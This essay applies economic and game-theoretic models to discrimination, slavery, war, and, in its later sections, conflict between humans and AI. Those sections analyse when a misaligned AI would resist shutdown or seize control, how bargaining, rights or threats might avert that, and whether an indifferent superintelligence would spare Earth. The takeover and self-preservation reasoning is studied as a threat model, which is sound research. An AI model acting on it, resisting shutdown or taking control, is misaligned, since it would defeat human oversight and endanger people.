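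Competition seems to reduce discrimination. American states began loosening restrictions on competition between banks in the 1970s, and in 2001 Sandra Black and Philip Strahan found that men's wages in banking fell by about 12% afterwards, while women's fell by only 3%. Protected banks had apparently shared their extra profits mainly with men. Devah Pager found more direct evidence in 2016 by following up employers from an earlier hiring experiment in New York. By 2010, 36% of those that had discriminated were out of business, compared with 17% of the others. The sample was small, and badly run firms may be more likely both to discriminate and to fail.

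Despite this pressure, discrimination has continued. In a study published in 2022, Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent about 83,000 fictitious applications for entry-level jobs to 108 of the largest American companies. They randomly gave each applicant a name common among either Black or white Americans. Employers contacted about a quarter of the applicants with white names, and the rate for those with Black names was 2.1 percentage points lower. The fifth of companies that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the lost contacts. In 2017, Lincoln Quillian and colleagues reviewed earlier experiments and found no decline in hiring discrimination against Black Americans since 1989.

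Kline and colleagues also found that more profitable companies tended to discriminate less. Becker's model predicts this, although the correlation does not show which causes which. Even so, some very large companies had evidently discriminated and survived.

Discrimination can survive competition partly because some owners are willing to pay for it. If 50 employees each work 2,000 hours a year and discrimination adds $1 an hour to their wages, it costs the owner $100,000 a year. An owner who makes $500,000 a year can afford that indefinitely. Rivals might offer to buy the business, but the owner may refuse because they value it for more than the money it makes. If strong competition cut the profit to $50,000, the owner could no longer afford to discriminate, which may be why competition narrows gaps without always closing them.

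Discrimination can also cost an employer very little. Suppose ten applicants are about equally good and an employer rejects one of them because of her name. The employer loses almost nothing, since the other nine are just as suitable, but the rejected applicant may miss out on a job. Competition discourages a harm only to the extent that the person doing it loses by it, and that loss can be much smaller than the harm.

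Discrimination is sometimes profitable, and competition then cannot be relied on to end it. Becker recognised that when customers or fellow workers are prejudiced, an employer who ignores their wishes may lose business or have to pay higher wages. Later economists added statistical discrimination, in which an employer with little information about an applicant uses race as a guide to productivity.

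Governments have also prevented competition from ending discrimination. A South Carolina law of 1915 barred Black and white textile workers from working in the same room, and for half a century the mills employed very few Black workers. James Heckman and Brook Payner found that Black employment in the mills rose sharply from about 1965, after federal law prohibited discrimination. The mills had competed with one another throughout, so competition alone had not been enough to end the discrimination.

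As Becker's model predicts, discrimination often costs a prejudiced employer money, but it doesn't follow that the employer will stop. That conclusion depends on money being the only gain that matters to the employer, and Becker's model starts with people who will give up money for something else.

### The belief that slavery was dying out

From the country's founding, people predicted that American slavery would end for economic reasons. At the Constitutional Convention of 1787, Oliver Ellsworth of Connecticut said that poor labourers would become so plentiful that slaves would be useless. Six years later Eli Whitney built a machine that separated cotton fibre from seed quickly, and cotton growing spread across the South. By 1860 slaveholders held nearly four million people.

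Some historians later argued that slavery would have ended for economic reasons even without the Civil War. In the early twentieth century the historian Ulrich Phillips argued that slave prices had risen so far ahead of cotton prices that few planters could still make money. Charles Ramsdell claimed in 1929 that slavery had almost run out of suitable land and would have collapsed on its own, perhaps within a generation.

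In 1958, the year of McGee's article, Alfred Conrad and John Meyer tested this belief by treating the purchase of an enslaved worker as an investment. They estimated the purchase price and the cost of land and equipment, the yearly income from cotton after upkeep, and how long the person was likely to live. The rate of return is the r that satisfies

cost = Σ (net income in year t)/(1 + r)^t

Conrad and Meyer found that most cotton plantations using slave labor returned 4.5 to 8%, compared with about 6% for the alternative investments they considered. For example, a planter who spent $1,400 and cleared $104 a year for 30 years would earn about 6%. Returns were 10 to 13% on the best land and could be as low as 2.2% on poor or exhausted land. Owners on poor land also profited by selling enslaved people to planters further west, so slavery was profitable even there.

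Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman went further in *Time on the Cross* (1974). They put the average return at about 10%, similar to that in manufacturing, and found that slaveholders in the 1850s expected slavery to prosper. They also calculated that Southern farming produced 35% more than Northern farming from the same land, labour and capital.

Gavin Wright pointed out that Fogel and Engerman's efficiency figures came from the 1860 census, which recorded an exceptional cotton harvest at a time of very high demand, so part of the apparent efficiency was luck with one crop. Paul David and Peter Temin objected to calling forced labour efficient, because owners could make people work in ways that no free worker would accept. Herbert Gutman showed that Fogel and Engerman had understated how often owners whipped people and broke up families. These criticisms badly damaged the book's account of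 how enslaved people lived and why plantations produced so much, but they did little to revive the idea that slaveholders were losing money.

Conrad and Meyer's method had a different weakness. Buyers bid up the price of a slave until the return was similar to that on other investments, so the return could look ordinary whether slavery was flourishing or declining. In 1961 Yasukichi Yasuba proposed a better test, which was whether the price of an adult slave exceeded the cost of raising a child to working age. As long as it did, slavery could support itself. He found that the price was higher than the cost, by a margin that was growing before the war.

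The prediction that slavery would end rested on a factual error, because a slaveholder, unlike Becker's employer, did not need to give up money to dominate other people. Adam Smith believed in 1776 that slave labour was the most expensive kind, but he expected slavery to persist wherever the law allowed it and the crop could bear the expense, because people love to domineer. He therefore avoided the false prediction despite his doubtful view of the costs. The prediction required both that slave labour be more expensive and that slaveholders care only about money.

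Slavery did terrible harm to the people it held, but the owners' accounts left out that harm, just as a factory farm's accounts leave out the suffering of its animals. Roger Ransom and Richard Sutch estimated that after emancipation the rural Black population worked 28 to 37% fewer hours per person. Much of the owners' profit had come from work that people refused to do once they had a choice.

The older view was right that slavery's profits depended heavily on cotton. Wright found that world demand for American cotton grew much more slowly after 1860, so slaveholders would probably have faced worse times even without a war. But a fall in demand would first have reduced the price of slaves, and buying them at the lower price would again have been profitable. By Yasuba's test, slavery would have stopped paying for itself only if that price fell below the cost of raising an enslaved child,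 and in 1860 it was far above that.

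## Why agents fight when a settlement would be cheaper

The argument that war is wasteful is stronger than most arguments that a harm is uneconomical, because a war has at least two sides and each can offer the other something for not fighting. A prejudiced employer or a slaveholder, by contrast, could decide alone whether to keep up a wasteful practice. Even if an AI expected to defeat humanity and profit from it, both sides would do better to agree on roughly the result that a war would bring and keep the resources they would have used to fight. Very capable agents should also be good at finding such agreements.

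In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist Fearon (1995) gave the standard form of the argument that both sides would do better to settle than to fight, and used it to explain why wars happen anyway.

### The bargaining range

Two sides, A and B, dispute something worth 1, such as a territory they could divide. A would win a war with probability p, and the winner takes everything. War costs A an amount c_A and B an amount c_B, so fighting is worth p − c_A to A and 1 − p − c_B to B. Both sides prefer peace if A's share, x, satisfies

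p − c_A < x < p + c_B

If A has a probability p = 0.6 of winning a war that would cost A 0.1 and B 0.15, both sides do at least as well as by fighting when A gets any share from 0.5 to 0.75. This bargaining range is as wide as the sum of the two costs, so some deal beats war whenever war costs anything.

Fearon argued that an explanation of a war has to say what prevented a deal that both sides would have preferred to fighting. Many theorists had shown only that one side expected to gain more from fighting than from leaving things as they were. Suppose A holds 0.3 of the territory and expects 0.5 from a war, while B expects only 0.25. A would gain by attacking, but a deal that gave A 0.55 and B 0.45 would leave both better off than a war would.

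The result assumes that neither side likes risk. If both valued a share s at only s², A would accept no less than about 0.71, while B would concede no more than 0.5. Fearon thought few leaders liked gambling this much, though scholars have since used acceptance of risk to help explain the 2022 invasion of Ukraine.

A settlement that both sides prefer to war can still be very bad for the weaker side. If an AI would win a war with probability 0.99 and lose 0.01 of what is at stake by fighting, it has no reason to leave humans more than 0.02. An argument that the two sides would settle rather than fight therefore doesn't limit how much humans might give up peacefully.

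### Most rivals do not fight

The historical record supports the argument. In 1996 Fearon and David Laitin pointed out that neighbouring ethnic groups mostly live in peace, even where the state is weak and they have grievances against each other. The economist Christopher Blattman makes the same point about rivals in general in *Why We Fight* (2022), and warns that people who study only wars overlook it. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, accepts that most conflicts do not end in war, but thinks there is a significant chance that a conflict between AI and humanity would.

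Studying only wars can mislead, as an invented example shows. Of 1,000 pairs of rivals, 10 went to war. The balance of power was shifting in 8 of those 10 pairs, and in 400 of the 990 that stayed at peace. About 98% of the pairs with a power shift therefore stayed at peace, although they were nearly six times as likely to fight as the pairs without one. Someone who looked only at the wars would find a power shift in 80% of them and might wrongly conclude that power shifts usually lead to war.

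Anyone who predicts a war between humans and AI therefore has to explain why bargaining would fail when it usually succeeds. But the record is weaker evidence about an AI that could permanently remove a rival with little loss to itself, because it comes from human groups, few of which could hope to do that.

The theory also cannot predict which disputes will turn violent, because an obstacle to bargaining makes war more likely but not certain. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and compares explaining a particular war to explaining why a tossed coin came up heads.

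### How bargaining fails

One obstacle to a settlement is private information. Suppose A puts its own chance of victory at 0.6, but B puts A's chance at only 0.3. If war would cost A 0.1 and B 0.15, A will accept no less than 0.5 and B will concede no more than 0.45, so they can't agree. Optimism rules out a deal whenever the two sides' estimates of their own chances add up to more than 1 plus the combined costs of war.

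Two sides that disagree about their relative strength could share what they know, but each gains by exaggerating its own. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, Japan's leaders knew much better than Russia's how good the Japanese army had become. Fearon observes that they could not just announce this, because the Russians would have had no reason to believe them. Explaining how they planned to win might have ruined the plan.

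A side may also risk war deliberately. Suppose A again has a 0.6 chance of victory and a cost of 0.1. B's cost is either 0.05 or 0.35 with equal probability, and only B knows which. A can demand 0.65, which B will accept in either case, or 0.95, which B will accept only if its cost is high. The larger demand gives A 0.95 half the time and a war worth 0.5 the other half, for an average of 0.725. This is more than 0.65, so A demands 0.95 and accepts an even chance of war. B cannot prevent this by saying that its cost is low, since it would say so in either case. Fearon proved that in a game of this type such talk changes neither the demand nor the risk of war, provided A does not choose its demand at random.

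A second obstacle is a commitment problem, in which a deal would benefit both sides but one cannot be trusted to keep it later. Fearon describes two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel. But each would most prefer to shoot the other in the back, and without a sheriff neither can convincingly promise not to. Meeting repeatedly does not help, because the one who is killed cannot retaliate.

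The same thing can happen in the numerical example. If attacking first raises A's chance of victory from 0.6 to 0.75, A needs at least 0.65 to hold back. If being attacked first lowers A's chance to 0.45, B can get 0.4 by attacking, so it will not concede more than 0.6. No division will then stop both sides from attacking, although both would prefer many divisions to war. Fearon doubts that such advantages often cause wars by themselves. In 1914 European leaders believed strongly in striking first, but they had been at peace for years with the same weapons. He thinks these advantages more likely narrow the range of divisions both sides would accept and make other obstacles harder to overcome.

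Finally, the two sides may be unable to divide what they want. The Franco-Prussian War, for example, grew out of a dispute over which prince should have the Spanish throne. Fearon finds indivisibility less convincing than the other explanations, because rivals can usually compensate each other with money or take turns. They can also draw lots, as Mafia bosses have reportedly done to share out construction contracts. Powell (2006) argues that indivisible stakes are really a commitment problem. Two sides could draw lots for a throne at the same odds as a war and avoid the losses of fighting, but the loser might refuse to accept the result.

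### Fighting before the other side grows stronger

The commitment problem that matters most for AI arises when one side is growing stronger. Suppose humans and an AI share a stake of 1 in each of two equal periods, and a war in the first period decides who gets everything in both. Humans would win now with probability 0.7 at a cost of 0.2, so fighting now is worth

2 × 0.7 − 0.2 = 1.2

If they wait, their chance of victory falls to 0.1, and a war would cost the AI only 0.05. The AI could then get 0.9 − 0.05 = 0.85 by fighting, so it would never leave humans more than 0.15. Even if it gave them everything in the first period, waiting would be worth at most

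1 + 0.15 = 1.15

Humans therefore attack, which leaves both sides worse off than a binding deal would. If the AI could commit to leaving humans 0.65 in each period, humans would get 1.3 and the AI 0.7. War gives humans 1.2 and the AI 0.6, minus whatever the AI loses in the fighting. Both sides know this, and neither has misjudged the other. They fight because nothing will make the AI keep the deal once it is stronger.

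Humans in this example could have a reason to fight even if they don't expect the AI to attack them later. As Fearon puts it, a declining power fears the peace it will have to accept. German leaders before 1914 worried about what a stronger Russia would demand in the Balkans. Russia could have promised restraint, but nobody could have enforced the promise once Russia's army had grown. Fearon doubts that this worry alone caused the war, but thinks it made Germany more willing to risk one.

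The war becomes avoidable if the AI's growth is limited. If humans kept a 0.15 chance of victory in the second period, the best terms the AI would accept would give them 0.2 then, which matches the value of attacking now. If the AI could dictate terms, humans would need to keep a 0.4 chance, because a war would cost them 0.2 and leave them with an expected 0.2. The AI would also benefit, getting 0.8 in the second period compared with less than 0.6 from a war now. Fearon notes that, for this reason, a rising state can gain by limiting its own strength.

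### When an AI would gain by confrontation

Humans might also be the threat that an AI wants to remove. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, asks when an AI would gain by seizing control so that nobody could shut it down. In his model the AI earns a reward of 1 at each step as long as it is running. Humans shut it down with probability s at each step. The AI values a reward one step later at γ times its present value, so a γ close to 1 means great patience. Confrontation costs C and the current step's reward, but makes every later reward safe. The AI gains by it if

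C < γ/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − s))

| Patience (γ) | Chance of shutdown at each step | Most the AI would pay to take control |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1% | 48.75 steps of reward |
| 0.99 | 0.1% | about 8 |
| 0.99 | 0 | nothing |
| 0.9 | 10% | 3.74 |
| 0.5 | 50% | nothing |

In Saklakov's formula, a misaligned AI has an incentive to confront humans only if it is patient, expects a real chance of shutdown, and would lose little enough by confronting them. This is narrower than his conclusion that such an AI will almost inevitably have that incentive.

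Two of his assumptions have opposite effects on how attractive takeover looks. He assumes that takeover always succeeds. If a failed attempt left the AI with nothing, the patient AI in the first row would need at least a 51% chance of success, even if the attempt had no other downside. He also assumes that takeover gives the AI no additional resources. If takeover doubled its reward at every step, the same AI would give up as many as 98 steps of reward to achieve it, even if humans were certain never to shut it down.

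Saklakov also argues that peace cannot last if an AI loses nothing by confrontation, because humans will see the danger and strike first. But he does not let the two sides bargain. His condition shows that the AI prefers confrontation to its present situation, but Fearon's objection is that it may still prefer some available deal to both. One possible deal, based on the table, is for humans to reduce the chance of shutdown from 1% to 0.1% at each step. The AI would then give up at most about 8 steps of reward to take control, instead of 48.75. However, humans would have to make that promise believable, and they would lose much of their protection against an AI that turned out to be dangerous.

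### Making peace pay

The most developed proposal for solving this problem comes from Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*. They consider AIs that have roughly human abilities and some unwanted goals. The law treats such an AI as its maker's property, so the company may delete or retrain it at will and the state will support the company. The AI therefore has reason to strike first, and humans have reason to act before it does. Salib and Goldstein represent the situation with these illustrative payoffs:

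| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AI leaves humans alone** | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

The two sides are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by attacking, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither attacked. An attack here is anything that permanently stops the other side from pursuing its goals, including shutting down the AI.

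A contract not to fight would not help, because the loser of a war would have no court in which to sue. Salib and Goldstein also reject giving AIs only a right not to be deleted. An AI would accept human control only if humans left it more than the 1,000 it could get by fighting. Humans would prefer this to leaving the AI alone only if they kept more than 3,000 for themselves. Both conditions can be met if there is 5,000 to share. If an unopposed attack brought only 3,999 to share, the game would still be a prisoner's dilemma, but no division would meet both conditions. Humans would also be tempted to withdraw the right because they would have to give up so much to honor it.

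One proposal would let AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damage. An AI could then trade a vaccine design for computing time, for example, and a court could enforce the bargain. In a model of this arrangement, each trade is worth 3 to each side, and an attack ends all future trade. After 1,667 trades each side has earned 5,001, more than it could have gained by attacking.

Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and say that including it would generally just increase the number of trades required. That is true only if the AI is patient enough. If each trade is worth δ times as much as the one before it, all future trade together is worth

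3/(1 − δ)

At δ = 0.999, all future trades together are worth 3,000, less than the 5,000 from an attack. Trade is worth more only if δ is above 0.9994, or equivalently, if the chance of the relationship ending is below 0.06% per trade. An AI that made thousands of trades a day could easily be that patient from one trade to the next. But an AI that expected to manage without humans after another thousand trades would expect only 3,000 from them.

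Their model also treats the 5,000 as everything the victor will ever have, but an AI that had seized the world's factories and computers could go on producing with them. Its choice then depends on whether it would produce more with humans than without them, and so on whether human work stays worth buying when an AI can do every task better. Patience favours peace in Salib and Goldstein's model and confrontation in Saklakov's because a patient AI chooses the option with the better future, and the two models make opposite assumptions about which option that is.

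Even if trade is worth more than an attack, fear can still lead to war. With rights in place the game becomes what game theorists call a stag hunt. Each side wants to cooperate if the other will, but would rather attack than be attacked. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge this, and think the high value of trade points towards cooperation. That depends on how high it is. If peaceful trade is worth V to each side, cooperating is the better choice only if the probability that the other side will cooperate is above

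1,000/(V − 4,000)

Each side has to be 99.9% sure that the other won't attack if V, the value of trade, is 5,001, but only about 17% sure if V is 10,000. Trade therefore needs to be worth much more than an attack to keep the peace between parties that distrust each other.

Evidence about humans gives the proposal some support. Salib and Goldstein cite a review that found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as finding the opposite. In a randomised experiment, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade were more likely to vote for peace. But in these cases neither side expected to outgrow its need for the other.

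Rights could help an AI outgrow that need by letting it accumulate wealth and buy computing power, so Salib and Goldstein would combine rights with duties, such as a ban on AIs improving themselves without human oversight. They expect penalties to work once AIs have property to lose. In the two-period example, such duties could keep humanity's chance of victory from falling to 0.1. Growth from trade would also help. If peace doubled the stake in the second period, humans could get up to 0.25 of it, and terms close to that maximum would make waiting worth more than war.

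They don't claim that rights would restrain an AI that could defeat humanity while losing almost nothing and had nothing to gain from trade. They write that "we are dead either way" if the first AIs considered for rights are that powerful.

### Why bargaining with an AI could be harder

Goldstein argues that humans and AIs would face unusually large obstacles to a settlement. They would have trouble agreeing on who would win a war, because no such war has ever happened, tests of AI abilities do not translate into odds of victory, and much of the fighting might take place on computer networks. This difficulty matters only if the two sides reach different estimates. They may do so because humans and AIs may reason differently from the same evidence. Many people may also assume that an AI could never resist, which would make them certain of a human victory and leave them little reason to offer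 anything.

Power could also shift faster between humans and AIs than it does between countries. Goldstein points to steady gains from more data and computing power, sudden jumps in ability, and AIs that improve other AIs. Some of the most obvious compromises would also shift power. An AI that accepted a reliable off-switch would weaken its position in every later negotiation, and humans who let an AI improve itself would weaken theirs.

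If humans and AIs did go to war, they might find it hard to limit the fighting. Human enemies sometimes observe obvious boundaries, such as a coastline or the line between soldiers and civilians, because each side has something similar to protect. Goldstein notes that AIs may have no cities or civilians, and that their computers may be inside human cities. He suggests making the two sides more alike, for instance by giving AIs a territory of their own, such as Antarctica. He also recommends measuring AI abilities better and limiting their growth. A territory would help only if AIs valued it, but better measurement and limits on growth would address problems that Fearon's model shows can cause war by themselves.

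In a 2022 essay, *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Jesse Clifton, Samuel Martin and Anthony DiGiovanni asked a broader question that also covers AIs fighting one another. They distinguish conflict that does not leave the AIs worse off from conflict that does, but that they lack the capabilities to avoid.

Conflict may not leave an AI worse off if it can restore itself from a backup, or if it is spiteful, meaning it values another agent's loss for its own sake. In Fearon's model, if each side valued the other's loss as much as its own gain, the bargaining range would vanish however destructive the war was. Any deal that was better for one side would be worse for the other by the same amount. More intelligence would not help such agents, because there would be no better deal to find. Whether an AI is spiteful depends on its goals, so the wastefulness of war does not rule out spite.

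When conflict would harm the AIs themselves, their ability to avoid it depends on whether they can prove what they know and bind themselves to agreements. AIs might do both much better than governments can, for example by letting others inspect their code. But an AI cannot inspect a human government in the same way, or be sure that the next government will keep the current one's promises. Even if AIs settle disputes among themselves with little loss, they could still fight humans, or make peace with one another on terms that harm humans.

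### Threats that nobody wants to carry out

Better commitments can also make wasteful harm more likely, because an agent can use them to make threats. Suppose an agent demands a payment of 10 and threatens a harm that would cost it 30 to inflict. If the target refuses, the agent gains nothing by inflicting the harm, so a cost argument implies that it will back down. A target that believes this will refuse.

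The agent can avoid this problem by arranging beforehand that it will have no choice. It might hand the decision to an automatic system, or adopt a fixed policy of carrying out every threat. If the target then gives in with probability q, the commitment is worth

10q − 30(1 − q)

This is positive whenever q is above 0.75. At q = 0.9 the agent gains 6 on average, and it carries out one threat in ten at a loss of 30. It accepted that risk when it made the commitment, so the loss does not stop it. An argument that threats are uneconomical therefore has to address whether the commitment was worth making, rather than whether the harm is worth inflicting afterwards.

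The agent doesn't need to gain anything from the harm itself. It might threaten people it has no interest in because another AI or a government cares about them. Fearon describes a related motive in small nations that fight wars they expect to lose so that they become known as hard to subjugate, much as a chain store may fight one competitor to discourage others.

Humans could protect themselves by committing in advance to a response that would leave an AI worse off if it attacked. Salib and Goldstein mention Russia's Dead Hand, which could launch nuclear weapons automatically even if an attack had killed the country's leaders. They suggest that humans might build a system that would cripple the production of advanced AI chips after an AI takeover, which could hurt an AI far more than it hurt people. This would deter an AI only if it knew about the system, believed it would work and could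 not disable it first, and a false alarm could do great damage.

Commitments are most dangerous when two sides make them at the same time. In the first example, A's share could be anything from 0.5 to 0.75. If A binds itself to accept no less than 0.7 while B binds itself to concede no more than 0.55, they fight, even though each would have preferred the other's terms to war. Clifton and his colleagues list this kind of miscoordination as one way even very capable agents could end up in damaging conflict. Because each side wants to commit first and make the other adapt, neither has much time to check whether the other has already committed.

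A target can discourage threats by becoming known for refusing them. If it gives in only half the time, the agent in the example loses 10 on average by making the threat, and an agent that knows this will not commit to it. But the policy protects the target only from agents that learn of it before they commit. An agent that has already committed will still inflict the harm if the target refuses, and both will lose.

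## Harm as a side effect, and whether an AI would spare Earth

Wars and robberies are deliberate, so the losses and effort they would involve give an attacker reason not to commit them. When harm is a side effect, the effort needed to prevent it makes the harm more likely. The owner of a factory that empties its waste into a river gains nothing from the dead fish, which die because a filter costs money.

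Let K be what it would cost an agent to avoid a harm, and W what avoiding it is worth to the agent, either because it cares about the victims or because someone rewards it for sparing them. The agent avoids the harm only if

W > K

An agent with nothing to gain from a deliberate harm won't give up anything to cause it, but it will cause a side-effect harm if avoiding that harm means giving up even a little for no benefit. A bound on side-effect harm therefore needs an upper limit on how much the agent would have to give up to avoid the harm and a lower limit on how much avoiding it is worth to the agent.

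### A gap for sunlight

People who want AI to develop faster often argue that a superintelligence would leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large. Yudkowsky answers them with a calculation in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*. Suppose an AI builds a Dyson sphere, a shell of collectors around the Sun that captures all its light. To keep Earth alive, the AI would have to leave a gap for the light that now reaches the planet.

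At Earth's distance d, the Sun's light has spread over a sphere with an area of 4πd². Earth, with radius r, blocks a disc with an area of πr². Its share is

πr²/(4πd²) = r²/(4d²) = (6.37 × 10^6 m)² / (4 × (1.496 × 10^11 m)²) ≈ 4.5 × 10^−10

or about one part in 2.2 billion. The same share of $170 billion, which Yudkowsky gives as the fortune of the French luxury-goods billionaire Bernard Arnault, is $77. Arnault does not hand out $77 to anyone who points out how little he would miss it. He might spend $77 on something he wanted, but then the wanting explains the purchase and his wealth explains very little.

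Some readers objected to the comparison because Arnault has given roughly $100 million to charity, so a prediction that such a rich man would spare something for the poor would have been correct. Others pointed out that humanity would only be asking to keep what it already has. Both objections are fair about Arnault, but they apply to an AI only if it has some human generosity or some respect for other people's property. Yudkowsky was attacking only the inference from the size of the solar system to the safety of Earth, and he is right that it fails, because if W is zero, it makes no difference how small K is.

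He adds that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, about five millionths of the sunlight that falls on Earth. An AI that wanted to keep people alive could do so in a much smaller solar system than ours.

The calculation assumes that some AI would want all the sunlight. An AI content with a few gigawatts would have no reason to build around the Sun. Yudkowsky replies that if a company's AI ran off to the woods with a solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another. He also thinks an unambitious AI might create an ambitious one to do its work. The first reply is stronger because it doesn't depend on how any particular AI thinks. If many companies keep building AIs, an ambitious one could still do harm even if most of the others have modest aims.

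### Why an indifferent AI would use Earth

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares lists several ways in which an AI that cared nothing for people would kill them. It could freeze Earth by taking the Sun's light, without touching anyone. It could also burn living things for energy. Soares recalls, without having rechecked the figure, that a square metre of the biosphere holds about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on the same area. The AI could get the same energy by waiting only ten days, but he argues that even a small head start would let it reach more galaxies before the expansion of the universe carries them out of range.

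His other reason is that people who had built one superintelligence could build a second, which might threaten the first, and killing them would be easier than watching them all. Carl Shulman, another writer on AI risk, disputed this in the comments. He estimated that an AI could assign several superintelligent guards to every person using an amount of energy that was not large compared with what people's bodies use.

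The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, commenting on the same essay, thought that the Dyson sphere and the burning of the biosphere mattered much less than ordinary industrial damage. An AI that expanded its industry as fast as possible would wreck the climate people live in, and many would die without the AI intending it.

### The price of sparing Earth

How much an AI would have to care can be worked out with a simple model. Call everything the AI could ever obtain 1. Sparing humanity costs it a fraction f of that, and it values human survival at w, measured in the same unit. If it spares humanity it ends up with 1 − f + w, and otherwise with 1. It therefore spares humanity if

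w > f

Christiano guessed that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources by killing everyone. If so, an AI that valued human survival at a millionth of its resources would spare people even if the gain from killing them were a hundred times his higher figure. He points out that a trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and that people spend far more than that on protecting animals, honouring gods they don't believe in and treating fictional characters well. He argues that when so little is at stake for the AI, a very slight preference for or against human survival would decide whether it spared people.

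An AI that can leave the solar system would lose little by giving up the sunlight needed to spare Earth. It would lose much more through delay, because galaxies are constantly moving out of reach. *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi, 2024) cites a calculation by the philosopher Toby Ord that a year's delay loses three galaxies, about one part in five billion of the reachable universe. If alien civilisations are also expanding, and the nearest are at least 100 million light years away, the loss could be as much as one part in 100 million. The table uses these figures and assumes that a galaxy has 100 billion stars and that the Sun is a typical star.

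| What the AI gives up | Fraction of everything it could obtain |
|---|---|
| Earth's sunlight, if it never leaves the solar system | 4.5 × 10^−10 |
| Earth's sunlight, if it can reach 15 billion galaxies | 3 × 10^−31 |
| One month's delay | 1.7 × 10^−11 |
| One year's delay | 2 × 10^−10 |
| One year's delay, with aliens expanding | up to 10^−8 |

Christiano thought keeping Earth livable would delay an AI by closer to a month than a year. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (September 2025), Greenblatt expects a delay of less than a month and puts the loss well below a billionth.

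The necessary concern is greater than these fractions suggest. Delay would lose the AI three galaxies a year, or nearly 10,000 stars a second, so an AI willing to give up a thousand stars for humanity would not wait even one second. One willing to give up a whole galaxy would accept a month's delay but not a year's. The model assumes that the AI values its last galaxy as much as its first. If each extra galaxy mattered less to it, weaker concern would be enough. But an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible would value every extra galaxy equally, and for it "one billionth" means all the paperclips it could make from fifteen galaxies.

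### When the price is higher

In some situations sparing people would cost an AI much more than a billionth. One is the danger Soares describes. If leaving humans alive adds a probability q that the AI will lose everything, the condition becomes roughly

w > f + q

An AI that had just taken over might face a 1% risk from human resistance, and slight concern for humans would then not be enough to make it spare them. Christiano accepts this for weak AIs, but he expects the risk to a strong AI to be negligible, because it could use less than a trillionth of its resources to push the chance of serious trouble from humans below one in a billion.

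Competition between AIs could also make sparing Earth a bigger sacrifice. Suppose two AIs are racing for control of the solar system and each expects to win half. If one loses a month by protecting Earth, and its expected share drops from 50% to 40%, it gives up a tenth of everything at stake to spare humanity. The two AIs together lose almost nothing, so both would gain by agreeing to slow down, but they may not be able to trust each other. Christiano considered this kind of conflict the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover.

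Greenblatt also considers impatient AIs. An AI that discounts the future by 10% a year loses about 0.8% of everything by waiting a month, which is millions of times more than a billionth. He adds that very impatient AIs would also be less interested in a takeover that took years to pay off, and more willing to accept a deal from humans. Even a patient AI with a slight wish to keep people alive might never act on it. People and organisations are bad at acting on tiny priorities unrelated to their main work, although an AI planning industry on a vast scale might be better at this.

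### Caring in the wrong way

Soares considers it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something resembling humans, but he doubts that it would express this by leaving actual people alone. He suggests that people who want to preserve nature might alter it thoroughly once they could, for example to stop wild animals from suffering. An AI that was fond of humans might similarly replace them with something it liked better.

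This can be added to the model. Let w be the value the AI places on existing humans and v the value it places on whatever else it would do with them or their planet. It spares them only if

w − v > f

If w is two millionths and v is three millionths, humans don't survive, even though the AI values them thousands of times more than the resources needed to keep them alive. The objection is serious because it applies however few resources survival takes. But it doesn't show that v is usually larger than w, and neither side has good evidence about that. Christiano's evidence is that humans, the only intelligent species anyone has observed, do devote a few resources to weaker creatures. Soares thinks the details of what humans care about are unlikely to recur in an AI, and that getting an AI to care even slightly in the right way is almost as hard as getting all its goals right.

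Slight concern for people might also protect them less than many hope. Greenblatt distinguishes three levels of sparing. An AI could preserve Earth, keep people alive in shelters while its industry boiled the oceans, or store and run digital copies of their minds. He estimates that the first would take less than a billionth of the AI's resources and the last perhaps a trillionth. An AI satisfied by any of the three would have a reason to choose the one that uses the fewest resources, and Soares counts most such outcomes as death.

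### Payment from elsewhere

W could be positive even if the AI didn't care about people, because someone else might pay it to spare them. Matolcsi proposes that if humans build a safe superintelligence, they should use some of their wealth to reward AIs that spared people in worlds where humans failed to build one.

The scheme works through simulations. The successful civilisation runs many simulated worlds, each containing people who are about to build advanced AI. When an AI takes over one of these worlds, the civilisation watches what it does. If the AI binds itself never to harm the people on its Earth, it receives ten planets in the real universe. If not, the best it can expect is a computer to run on. An AI that takes over the real Earth can't tell whether it is in one of the simulations. Let P be the probability it gives to being in one. Sparing Earth costs it one planet if the world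 is real and gains it ten if not, so it does better by sparing Earth if

10P > 1 − P

which holds whenever P is above 1/11, or about 9%. The AI has to bind itself early, before it becomes capable enough to find out which world it is in. Afterwards it may learn that its world is real, but by then it can no longer change its mind.

If an AI would lose most from the delay that sparing Earth causes, one planet is far too small a reward, and the reward has to grow with that loss. Matolcsi thinks humanity could provide enough, because one ten-millionth of its resources would cover ten times the largest loss in the table.

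Soares's main objection, as Matolcsi reports it, is that humanity's chance of success may be too small for the survivors to offer much. If our world is 75 lucky coin-tosses away from succeeding, there are 2^75, or about 4 × 10^22, failed worlds for each successful one. The reachable universe has only about 1.5 × 10^21 stars, so even if the survivors gave up everything, they could offer only about one star for every 25 lost worlds. Matolcsi replies that the AI need not calculate the odds from our present position, because any civilisation roughly like ours could have made the offer, including those whose history diverged from ours 200 years ago and went better.

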